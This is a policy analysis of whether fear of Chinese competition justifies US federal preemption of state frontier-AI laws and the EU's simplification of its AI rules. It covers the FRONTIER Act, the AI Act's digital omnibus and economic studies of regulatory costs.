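This makes the China argument for preemption quite different from the one OpenAI made in 2025. If publishing a framework slows a developer, it does so whether California or the federal government requires it. The draft could have saved companies only the work of handling small differences between three similar laws and whatever other states might have added over the next three years. The second saving might have been larger, but its size depended on laws that nobody had written yet.

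Obernolte nevertheless justified the draft by saying it would ensure that the United States "continues to lead the world in AI". Trahan said it would address the technology's dangers without stifling innovation, and would allow the country to set the global standard. Neither named China in these statements. Both used American leadership, previously an argument against rules, to argue for a federal rule. Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, had done the same in May when it promised a national framework that would beat China. The super PAC did not commit to any particular duties, so it is unclear whether it would have supported a strict framework.

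Groups concerned with AI safety disliked the exchange. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who headed Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Their position resembled Blackburn's a year earlier, although the draft offered far more in return than the moratorium had.

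In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, partly to spare companies from state rules. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would require them to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. It would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Developers would not ordinarily need permission to release a model, so this isn't licensing. But SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

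In return, the bill as introduced barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not on liability. Congress would have taken over the lightest state duties and left lawsuits, a less predictable burden, to the states. One explanation is that a federal law can easily replace duplicate reporting requirements, while state courts have always handled most injury claims. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations praising the bill, and CCIA was not among them.

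### After the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people opposed because of how much electricity and water they use, so the figure doesn't measure how many voters wanted rules for frontier models or rejected warnings about China.

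The result changed what Trahan had to concede. In her outline of 19 November, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause became a floor that states could exceed. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues reported in Politico that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

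A federal floor would not achieve most of what the China argument for preemption was meant to achieve, because developers would have to meet the federal standard everywhere and any stricter standard a state added. Companies would benefit somewhat if states dropped laws that were weaker or merely different, but California could still set stricter rules.

By 1 December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the proposals in the table.

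| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in exchange | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten-year bar on enforcement | None | Struck out by the Senate |
| White House framework, March 2026 | One national standard | "Minimally burdensome" | A proposal to Congress |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about AI development | Safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day | Followed by the FRONTIER Act |
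| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar on new duties in transparency, audits and incident reporting | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Not passed; under revision |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Stricter state laws survive | Adds duties on recursive self-improvement | Outline published, but no full text |

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Any later bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. It would also compete with bills that go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it, and other members have proposed letting people sue developers over hacking by AI agents. Scott Wiener won a seat in the House and intends to seek federal safety requirements with independent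 checks.

Members of Congress still worry about China, but that worry now leads to more support for controls on chips than for limits on state law. House leaders from both parties want the annual defence bill to restrict chip sales to China. An attempt to include preemption in the previous year's defence bill failed. A new bipartisan House caucus wants to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, and plans to write its own bills.

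The states may act first. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. If those states pass AI laws, companies will have a better case that they face a patchwork of rules, but Congress will be less willing to override those laws.

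## The EU: competitiveness and the simplification of AI rules

The European Union (EU) already had an AI law while the US Congress was arguing over whether to pass a national one. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and politicians and companies were soon asking the EU to delay or trim it. The EU uses the term "simplification" for its programme of delaying, merging or withdrawing digital rules to reduce burdens on companies. Supporters of simplification, like people who make the China argument, warn that rules cause a region to lose its place in a technological race. But Europe had no lead in frontier AI to lose, and Europeans usually worried most about falling behind American companies.

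### Models, uses and lawsuits

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and for high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These extra requirements are the EU's frontier duties. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

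The high-risk duties depend on what a system is used for, such as running critical infrastructure or making decisions in health care, so they can apply to a software company that has never trained a frontier model. A frontier developer owes none of these duties if nobody uses its model in a high-risk setting.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, never became law. It would have helped people suing over harm from AI to prove their case. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage, and would have applied a "presumption of causality". If a patient had shown that a hospital's software supplier was at fault, for example, the court would have presumed that the fault led to the injury unless the supplier disproved it.

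The original proposal did not target frontier developers specifically, but in September 2024 a study for the Parliament recommended extending it to general-purpose models.

### Draghi's report

Much of the later debate goes back to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote at the Commission's request. Draghi listed five regulatory barriers that stop technology companies from growing. One was the EU's habit of dictating business practices in advance to avert possible risks. His example was the AI Act's extra requirements for frontier models, which apply above a compute threshold that he said some leading models already exceeded. This is an odd criticism, because lawmakers chose a threshold to cover the leading models.

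The other four barriers were costly patent procedures, differing national requirements, limits on storing and processing data, and inconsistent rules for selling to governments. Draghi concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, could afford to comply with these rules. This is the argument about start-ups, with American companies as the likely winners. The AI Act also binds American developers that offer their models in Europe, so their advantage over European developers comes from their size, not from an exemption.

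Draghi was blunter in public than in his formal recommendation. ANSA (2024) reported that he said of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "we are self-destructing, we are killing our companies". The recommendation, as quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, was to simplify the GDPR, have member states apply it in the same way, and prevent it from overlapping with the AI Act.

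He compared Europe with both the United States and China, but in AI the gap he described was mainly with the United States. Since 2017, American developers had produced about 70 percent of foundation models, which are large models adaptable to many tasks. Three American companies held more than 65 percent of the European cloud market. American companies received 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent.

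China worried Draghi more as a manufacturer. It competed directly with euro-area exporters in almost 40 percent of sectors, up from 25 percent in 2002, especially in clean technology and electric vehicles. He also expected AI to transform car design and production, so his report could support a European version of the China argument, that a Chinese carmaker might gain if the high-risk duties slowed a German carmaker's use of AI. That argument would count against rules on using AI in industry, but not against the duties on training frontier models.

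### Vance in Paris and the end of the liability directive

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting European-style precaution.

Vance singled out the GDPR, which he said burdened small companies, and the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, according to The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation*. Neither law sets duties specifically for frontier models. He was chiefly defending American companies. CBS News quotes him as saying the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on them, and he thought doing so was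 also a mistake for those governments' own countries.

Vance did not name China, though he plainly had it in mind (TAG24's *JD Vance takes aim at European regulation and Beijing*). He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech and watch users, and authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armed forces (Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said Washington would block such efforts and that other countries should avoid partnerships with those regimes. He made this complaint separately from his complaint about European rules, and did not argue that those rules helped China by slowing American developers. President Emmanuel Macron of France closed the summit by defending Europe's approach and calling for international governance of AI (Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI*).

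On the day of the speech, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal. *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive following criticism from US Vice President* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) connected the decision to the criticism at the summit.

Some evidence supports the Commission's own explanation. More than two years after the proposal, national governments had held only preliminary discussions, and in December 2024 members of the Parliament's legal affairs committee disagreed about whether the directive was needed. In Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the legal scholar Cristina Frattone accepted that American opposition might have influenced the Commission but thought the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

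Work on the directive was still under way when the Commission predicted that negotiations would fail. On 21 January Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, had set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026, and a six-week consultation began on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). Poland, which chaired meetings of the national governments at the time, also wanted to continue.

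The coincidence of dates is weak evidence that Vance caused the withdrawal. The Commission would normally have drafted its work programme before the day of adoption, although it could have anticipated American hostility before the speech. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* noted that the technology industry had also been asking for simpler rules. Even if American pressure did matter, it would not follow that the Commission had accepted a claim about China, because Vance had framed that pressure as a defence of American companies.

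European legislators were divided over the Commission's plan to withdraw the AI liability directive. Some protested, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. But in May the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. Critics outside the Parliament called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", while people in the industry hoped it would simplify a patchwork of rules (ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

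Frattone thought the withdrawal affected victims more than businesses. The directive would have changed how claimants proved their cases but left each country to decide who was liable and by what standard, so companies would still have needed advice on many national laws. A revised directive on defective products, which now covers software, also remained in place. Dropping the AI proposal therefore reduced developers' exposure to lawsuits, but Europe still had much of the legal uncertainty that opponents of SB 1047 complained about in California.

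### The request to stop the clock

In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. Abiri quotes its aim of becoming "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence", a phrase that names no rival. The plan called for simpler rules. Freshfields' *AI Continent Action Plan calls for simplification of EU data rules* explains that companies wanted them because EU digital laws often overlapped or even conflicted, and the AI Act had added risk-management, transparency and incident-reporting duties that resembled existing ones. A company could object to this duplication without objecting to the duties themselves.

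In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for much more. In an open letter published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, they urged the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The pause would cover both the general-purpose duties due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, signed the letter, but most signatories had more at stake as users of AI than as developers of frontier models. They included Airbus, Lufthansa, the supermarket chain Carrefour and the sugar producer Südzucker.

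The executives blamed "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" for putting Europe's ambitions at risk. They cited Draghi and the demands of "global competition", but named neither China nor the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025), however, reported that the companies feared failing to keep up with development in both countries. That is a reasonable reading of "global competition", but counting such reports would overstate how often European companies themselves invoked China.

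The CEOs' best argument was that the general-purpose duties were a month away and the Commission still had not published the code of practice that would show developers how to comply. But the Commission could not yet punish developers for breaching the duties. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said enforcement would begin in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*).

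Some governments wanted a delay too. In June, Poland had suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic had asked for at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice president responsible for technology, considered postponement, but only if the code of practice was not ready in time. The Commission then kept to its timetable.

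The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* made a narrower request. It asked to delay only enforcement of the high-risk duties, arguing that most of the technical standards for meeting them were late. Without a standard, a company that builds AI for hospitals has to guess which tests and records will satisfy a regulator. It may test too little and break the law, or spend months on work that nobody will require. This is a good reason to expect delay, and it doesn't depend on foreign competition.

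Civil society groups opposed both a delay and new negotiations over the law's contents in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Other experts defended the code of practice against late attacks. Among them, Catelijne Muller criticised the "false narrative that regulation stifles innovation" (ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks*). She argued that AI had never been exempt from the law, and that a car should not hit people whether a person or a computer drives it. Her argument is a strong defence of having rules, but it doesn't show how much time or money these particular rules would require.

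By September 2025 Draghi was no longer asking for relief from the general-purpose duties. In a speech in Brussels, he said that the code of practice, which most major developers had signed, and new guidelines from the Commission had "clarified responsibilities". He wanted a pause only for the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". Markeviciute (2025), in *Five takeaways for tech from Draghi's speech*, criticized him for not examining how the code affected developers' use of training data. Draghi was harder on the GDPR, which he said had raised European companies' data costs by about 20 percent. According to Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he also preferred that enforcement of the AI Act be based on assessments after the fact.

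### The digital omnibus

On the day of Draghi's speech, the Commission asked for views on a package to simplify its digital laws. *Can Brussels change*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, called the package a direct response to Draghi's finding that overregulation was making it harder for European companies to compete with the United States and China. The main part, the digital omnibus, followed in November 2025 as a single proposal to amend several laws. It extended well beyond AI to a rulebook that I-Com (2026) described as covering privacy, data sharing, cybersecurity and digital identity.

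*Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Parliament's industry committee, supported part of the case for simplification. It found that each of the main digital laws was well targeted on its own, but that together they created significant complexity. This is a reason to merge or coordinate duties, but it doesn't by itself justify delaying them or dropping the protection they provide.

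The part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The amendments also tightened the law by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

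The companies did not get the pause they requested on the duties for general-purpose AI, but some in the industry were still pressing for one in spring 2026.

| Rule | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Adoption by February 2026, on Voss's timetable | Formally withdrawn in October 2025 |
| High-risk duties | Most to apply from August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
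| General-purpose model duties, including the frontier duties | To apply from August 2025 | Kept, with enforcement from August 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |

The Commission dropped its proposed liability directive, while the reporting duties for frontier developers survived. This seems to fit the hypothesis that liability attracts more resistance than transparency, but there are simpler explanations. The directive was only a proposal, so the Commission could drop it without repealing anything. The standards for high-risk systems were late, while the code of practice for general-purpose models was ready and most of the major developers had accepted it. The outcomes alone cannot show whether fear of China affected any of the three decisions.

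### Which rival, and which rule

The principal texts of the European debate compare as follows.

| Text | Rival | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Draghi report, September 2024 | The United States and China, but mainly the United States in AI | The frontier duties, the GDPR and overlaps between laws |
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | China by allusion, though not as a reason to cut EU rules | The Digital Services Act and the GDPR |
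| AI Continent plan, April 2025 | None in its stated aim | Overlapping digital rules |
| Company letter, July 2025 | Neither country named | Both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties |
| Digital omnibus, November 2025 | The United States and China, on Slaughter and May's reading | The accumulated digital rules and the high-risk timetable |

Most of the European case for simplifying AI rules came from a general fear of falling behind, rather than from concern about China in particular. Europeans who asked for simplification wanted to close a gap, not keep a lead, and their case would have been almost the same if China had no AI industry, because American companies would still have been ahead. Supporters sometimes named both countries. *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, warned that the EU would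 keep falling behind unless it caught up with the United States and China in developing and adopting AI.

A European official could still make the China argument on behalf of the whole alliance. If the AI Act slowed OpenAI or Google, it would reduce the American lead over China, which might hurt Europe too. But this argument would apply mainly to the frontier duties, which Draghi had stopped opposing by 2025 and the omnibus left in force.

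### What else explains Europe's gap

Draghi's own report provides the strongest evidence against blaming the AI Act for Europe's weakness in digital technology. He traced that weakness to an industrial structure that had hardly changed in twenty years, with carmakers still leading research spending while American investment moved into software. In 2021 European companies spent about half as much on research and innovation as American ones as a share of GDP, a difference of around €270 billion.

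Capital was also scarce. Funds in the EU raised 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. Draghi attributed this partly to low demand for funding, because start-ups facing a fragmented European market have weaker growth prospects and so seek less money. Of the 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) still described the fragmented market as an obstacle to rapid change.

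European companies paid two to three times as much as American ones for electricity, which adds to the cost of running data centres. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, Draghi attributed American strength in AI mainly to the size of the three largest cloud companies, their partnerships with developers such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital.

Regulation is also part of this account, because differing national rules help fragment the market. But Draghi did not estimate how much each cause contributed, and the AI Act can explain very little of the gap he measured. His figures on models and start-ups cover years before the Act entered into force, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began only in August 2025. At most, companies and investors may have held back because they expected the law, which more than 150 executives had warned against in 2023.

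The AI Now Institute's *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024) criticized Draghi for treating American dominance in cloud computing and foundation models as proof of Europe's deficiencies, and argued that policy should serve the public interest instead of competitiveness. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, called the choice between digital regulation and innovation false in the title of a 2024 article.

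The frontier duties could still widen the gap, and their cost would be harder on a small developer than on Google. But Draghi expected training a leading model to cost $1 billion soon and $10 billion by 2030. A European company that cannot raise that much will not reach the frontier even if the EU repeals the duties. For a company that can, documentation and risk assessment would probably be a small part of the budget.

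## Whether binding rules slow frontier developers

The first premise of the China argument is that binding rules slow developers down. Rules could do this by adding paperwork, requiring a wait before release, exposing developers to legal damages, or deterring them from building or releasing a model at all. A large budget helps much more with some of these problems, such as paperwork, than with others.

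### Which rules impose which costs

| Cost | Rules that mainly impose it | How far money helps |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Transparency duties and audits | A developer can hire more staff |
| Delay before release | Licensing and compulsory pre-release testing | The agency controls most of the wait |
| Expected legal damages | Liability | A developer can pay or insure, if it can estimate the risk |
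| Decisions not to build or release | Liability, refused licences and bans on risky releases | Very little |

Expected legal damages are the probability of a successful claim multiplied by its likely size. A hypothetical 1 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion award has an expected cost of $20 million a year, which a large developer could afford. But if the developer's lawyers cannot tell whether the chance is 1 percent or 10 percent, it may test the product for longer or cancel it.

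A ban on risky releases can have the same effect. New York's RAISE Act, as it stood in October 2025, prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The chart labels the provision "strict liability", which normally means paying for harm regardless of the care taken, but the word "unreasonable" lets a developer defend the care it took. A developer with worrying test results might still delay releasing its model, as the law intended.

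A later release does not always slow research. A developer that holds a model back for two months can still use it in-house, for example to write code for its successor, though it loses two months of revenue and customer feedback. The delay may take less than two months off the lead over China. Brad Smith of Microsoft told the Senate that the race depends on whose technology the rest of the world adopts. If so, all of the delay matters.

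### What the GDPR did to investment and apps

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018, so economists have had far longer to study it than any law on frontier AI. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared changes in the number of venture-capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of deals for European ventures fell 26.1 percent relative to American ones, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 percent for ventures that relied more on data and 30.3 percent for those up to three years old. It was largest in the first six months.

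Comparing the two regions removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a worldwide fall in share prices. But the method could exaggerate the GDPR's effect if investors moved money from Europe to the United States, because that would lower one figure and raise the other. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes this concern less serious. The method could also understate the effect, because the GDPR applies to American companies that handle Europeans' data.

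The researchers suggested that the main causes were the direct cost of handling data under the new rules and uncertainty about which compliance methods the authorities would accept. The uncertainty resembles the complaint about SB 1047's "reasonable care" standard, and it suggests that a vague rule can discourage investment before anyone has paid a fine.

A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63 percent relative to deals in American ventures. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98 percent, but that result was not statistically significant. Joint deals between European and American investors became about 37 percent more likely, which partly offset the decline. Foreign investors seem to have wanted a local partner who understood the law. A start-up with a single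 backer unfamiliar with the law would suffer more from this than Google or OpenAI, whose investors can pay for legal advice.

The largest reported effect comes from the market for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47.2 percent. Using a model of supply and demand, it also estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

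Kollnig and Binns (2022), two computer scientists at Oxford, disputed the cause in *Response*. They pointed out that Google had begun purging outdated and low-quality apps at about the same time. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no similar drop. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and decided the timing did not fit, but they had overlooked this purge. Kollnig and Binns accepted that the GDPR might have made some apps unviable. Their objection makes the figure of one third hard to trust, and stricter screening by Google could also explain part of the fall in new apps.

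It is much less of a problem for another part of the study, a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Decisions like these are the effect that official accounts of compliance spending are most likely to miss. The answers are self-reported, and the survey leaves out developers who had already gone out of business.

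The GDPR combines paperwork, limits on the use of personal data, and fines of up to 4 percent of a company's annual revenue. The investment and app studies measure the effect of the whole law, so they cannot show whether a disclosure duty slows a company less than the threat of a large penalty.

### A size threshold in France

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, studied a different kind of rule, French labour law, which becomes much more demanding when a company reaches 50 employees. If the extra duties discourage innovation, companies just below the threshold should be the most reluctant to innovate, because success would make them grow past it. The economists found that fewer companies innovated just below the threshold, and that those companies responded less when demand for their products rose. According to ITIF (2021), an early version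 of the study used patents to measure innovation at more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007.

Aghion and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole country. In the working paper, they calculated that the regulation lowered French innovation by about 5.4 percent. The published figure is 5.7 percent, according to a summary in IDP's *Regulation and Innovation*. Four-fifths of the working paper's estimated loss came from companies innovating less, and the rest from other effects, such as fewer companies entering the market.

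The loss was confined to incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Aghion and colleagues wrote that a company willing to risk the heavier duties will "swing for the fence", because a small success would not bring much growth to pay for the costs of crossing the threshold. In an article for ThePrint, they wrote that France's rules could still be worth having if society valued job security highly enough, but that ordinary estimates of the rules' cost are too low because they ignore lost innovation.

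SB 53's compute threshold could work in a similar way, since the law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2025). A company catching up with the leaders might keep its next training run just below the threshold. The leaders could do so only by giving up larger models, which would be a far greater burden than filing reports. A threshold effect like the French one would therefore probably slow the companies behind the leaders, while the China argument is mainly about the leaders.

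The finding about radical innovation is harder to apply to frontier AI. Developers often build a new frontier model from many small improvements in data, software and chips, though the result may look like a radical advance. A rule that discouraged those improvements could slow frontier development, even though regulation did not hold back French companies' most radical inventions.

### Large developers and small ones

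Research on profits also suggests that the effect of regulation depends on company size. Frey and Presidente's *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024) compared companies more and less exposed to European markets, before and after the GDPR. Technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent, but their sales did not fall. An earlier working paper with the same title (2022) had found that profits fell by an average of 8 percent across all the companies it studied. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while small ones' profits fell by almost twice the average.

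The 8 percent figure soon appeared in the debate about China. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, cited it as evidence of what American AI laws might do. The subheading asked whether Congress was about to "hand China the AI future". But the commentary also acknowledged that reporting and compliance costs "tend not to affect big tech firms". If so, the figure is weak evidence of whether a rule would slow the companies that determine the American lead.

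The studies of small companies probably overstate the burden of paperwork on frontier developers and are a poor guide to the effects of licensing or liability. A large developer can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in revenue, but its size doesn't shorten a two-month wait for a licence, and it has more money for a claimant to win in court.

### Estimates of compliance costs

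The Brookings commentary put the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act at €400,000 per company, about $423,000, and included a projection that the Act would cut AI investment in Europe by 20 percent over five years. It did not specify the size of the company, or whether the cost came from the duties on frontier models or those on high-risk uses. If a company of the kind Draghi described spends $1 billion to train a model, $423,000 is about 0.04 percent of that. Even if the frontier duties cost ten times as much, they would add less than half a percent.

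American estimates are no firmer. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls existing figures for the cost of AI rules "notoriously unreliable". Its author, Will Rinehart, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their companies would need to comply with new Californian privacy rules and with a reporting rule from the US Commerce Department. The chatbots consistently gave much higher figures than the official estimates. This is a reason to check the official estimates against real companies' records, but the chatbots' figures are not measurements, because they had no such records to work from and may have repeated complaints in their training data.

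Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, used the same method to estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost each company between $2 million and $6 million over ten years. That could be a heavy burden for a small employer that uses software to sort job applications. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, even $6 million over ten years would average about 0.1 percent of revenue. AB 1018 covered AI used in decisions about people, so its cost is not direct evidence of what SB 53 would cost.

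Business groups' evidence also comes mostly from companies that use AI. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reported that 65 percent of small businesses worried about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The survey covers what small business owners expect, so it doesn't show whether rules delay frontier developers.

Critics of preemption draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. An essay on the New York State Senate's website, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, argues that the costs would be "trivial for trillion dollar companies" and says that opponents of state laws "don't even bother to estimate" them. The cost of paperwork is probably trivial for such companies, but the cost of a delay that an agency controls probably is not.

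### The case that good rules cost little

Other researchers argue that regulation can make companies more innovative, and Abiri uses their work to attack the "low drag" assumption that safety rules seriously slow companies. The best-known version of the argument is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter. He and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules prompt companies to find better methods, and that the savings can offset part of the cost of compliance, or more than all of it. In a later review that Abiri also cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded more modestly that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage innovation in cleaner technology.

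The review is good evidence against the idea that regulation always cripples an industry. It is weaker evidence that AI rules would speed up American developers, because the extra innovation came in the area the rules covered. VoxEU's *How data privacy regulation shaped firm performance globally* reports a similar pattern after the GDPR, with a marked increase in patents by information-technology companies, including patents for software that manages people's consent to share data. By analogy, safety rules might produce better tests and safeguards. Those would make AI safer and later compliance cheaper, but would make models more capable only if the same techniques happened to improve capability too.

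Anu Bradford's "The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation" addresses technology companies directly. As Abiri summarises it, she attributes most of Europe's gap with the United States to fragmented and shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. She accepts that digital rules impose real costs, especially on smaller firms. Her argument is compatible with the study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, because the GDPR could have reduced investment in European start-ups by a quarter even if American companies would have been far ahead anyway. For premise 1, the size of that reduction matters more than the main cause of the gap.

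Abiri also gives examples of regulators who made approval faster. Britain's financial regulator let selected companies test new products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", and their average authorisation time was 40 percent shorter than under the usual process. Participants also raised more money. But regulators choose which companies to admit, so the successful ones might have done well anyway.

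His example from medicine is more relevant to licensing. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress introduced fees in 1992 to pay for reviews and made further reforms. This shows that the length of a licensing delay depends heavily on the agency's staff and deadlines. But even 9.9 months would be a very long wait for an AI developer, so an AI agency would have to work much faster than the FDA did after the reforms.

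Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be costly. He cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and burdened small banks most. He concludes that how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. The evidence supports this conclusion, but it doesn't settle whether premise 1 holds for any particular AI bill.

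### CCIA's $600 billion

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, claims that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. This is by far the largest figure on the cost of state AI laws.

The smaller part, $39 billion, is money saved on government contracts. Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. He cites CCIA's own finding that workers who use AI are 15 percent more productive, and assumes that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He gives no evidence that state laws reduce the use of AI by anything close to 20 percent.

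The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, which Wagener derives from a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, estimated that AI would make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be. Wagener converts this into about $659 billion of extra output in 2035 and assumes that the government collects 17.3 percent of it, or $114 billion. He makes the same calculation for each earlier year and adds up the results.

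In Wagener's table, the column that includes AI's entire contribution to the economy is headed "GDP With Federal Preemption of State AI Regs". But Arnon's projection compares an economy that uses AI with one that doesn't, and does not mention preemption. Wagener's total would therefore be right only if state laws would otherwise prevent AI from adding anything to the economy for ten years. In his text, he makes the much weaker claim that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

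The two halves of the estimate are also inconsistent. If preemption increases AI use by 20 percent, as assumed in the first half, it should be credited with roughly 20 percent of the tax gain. That would reduce the $561 billion to about $112 billion and the total to about $151 billion, which would still depend on an unsupported guess. Arnon's own "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. CCIA's figure for preemption alone is 50 percent higher.

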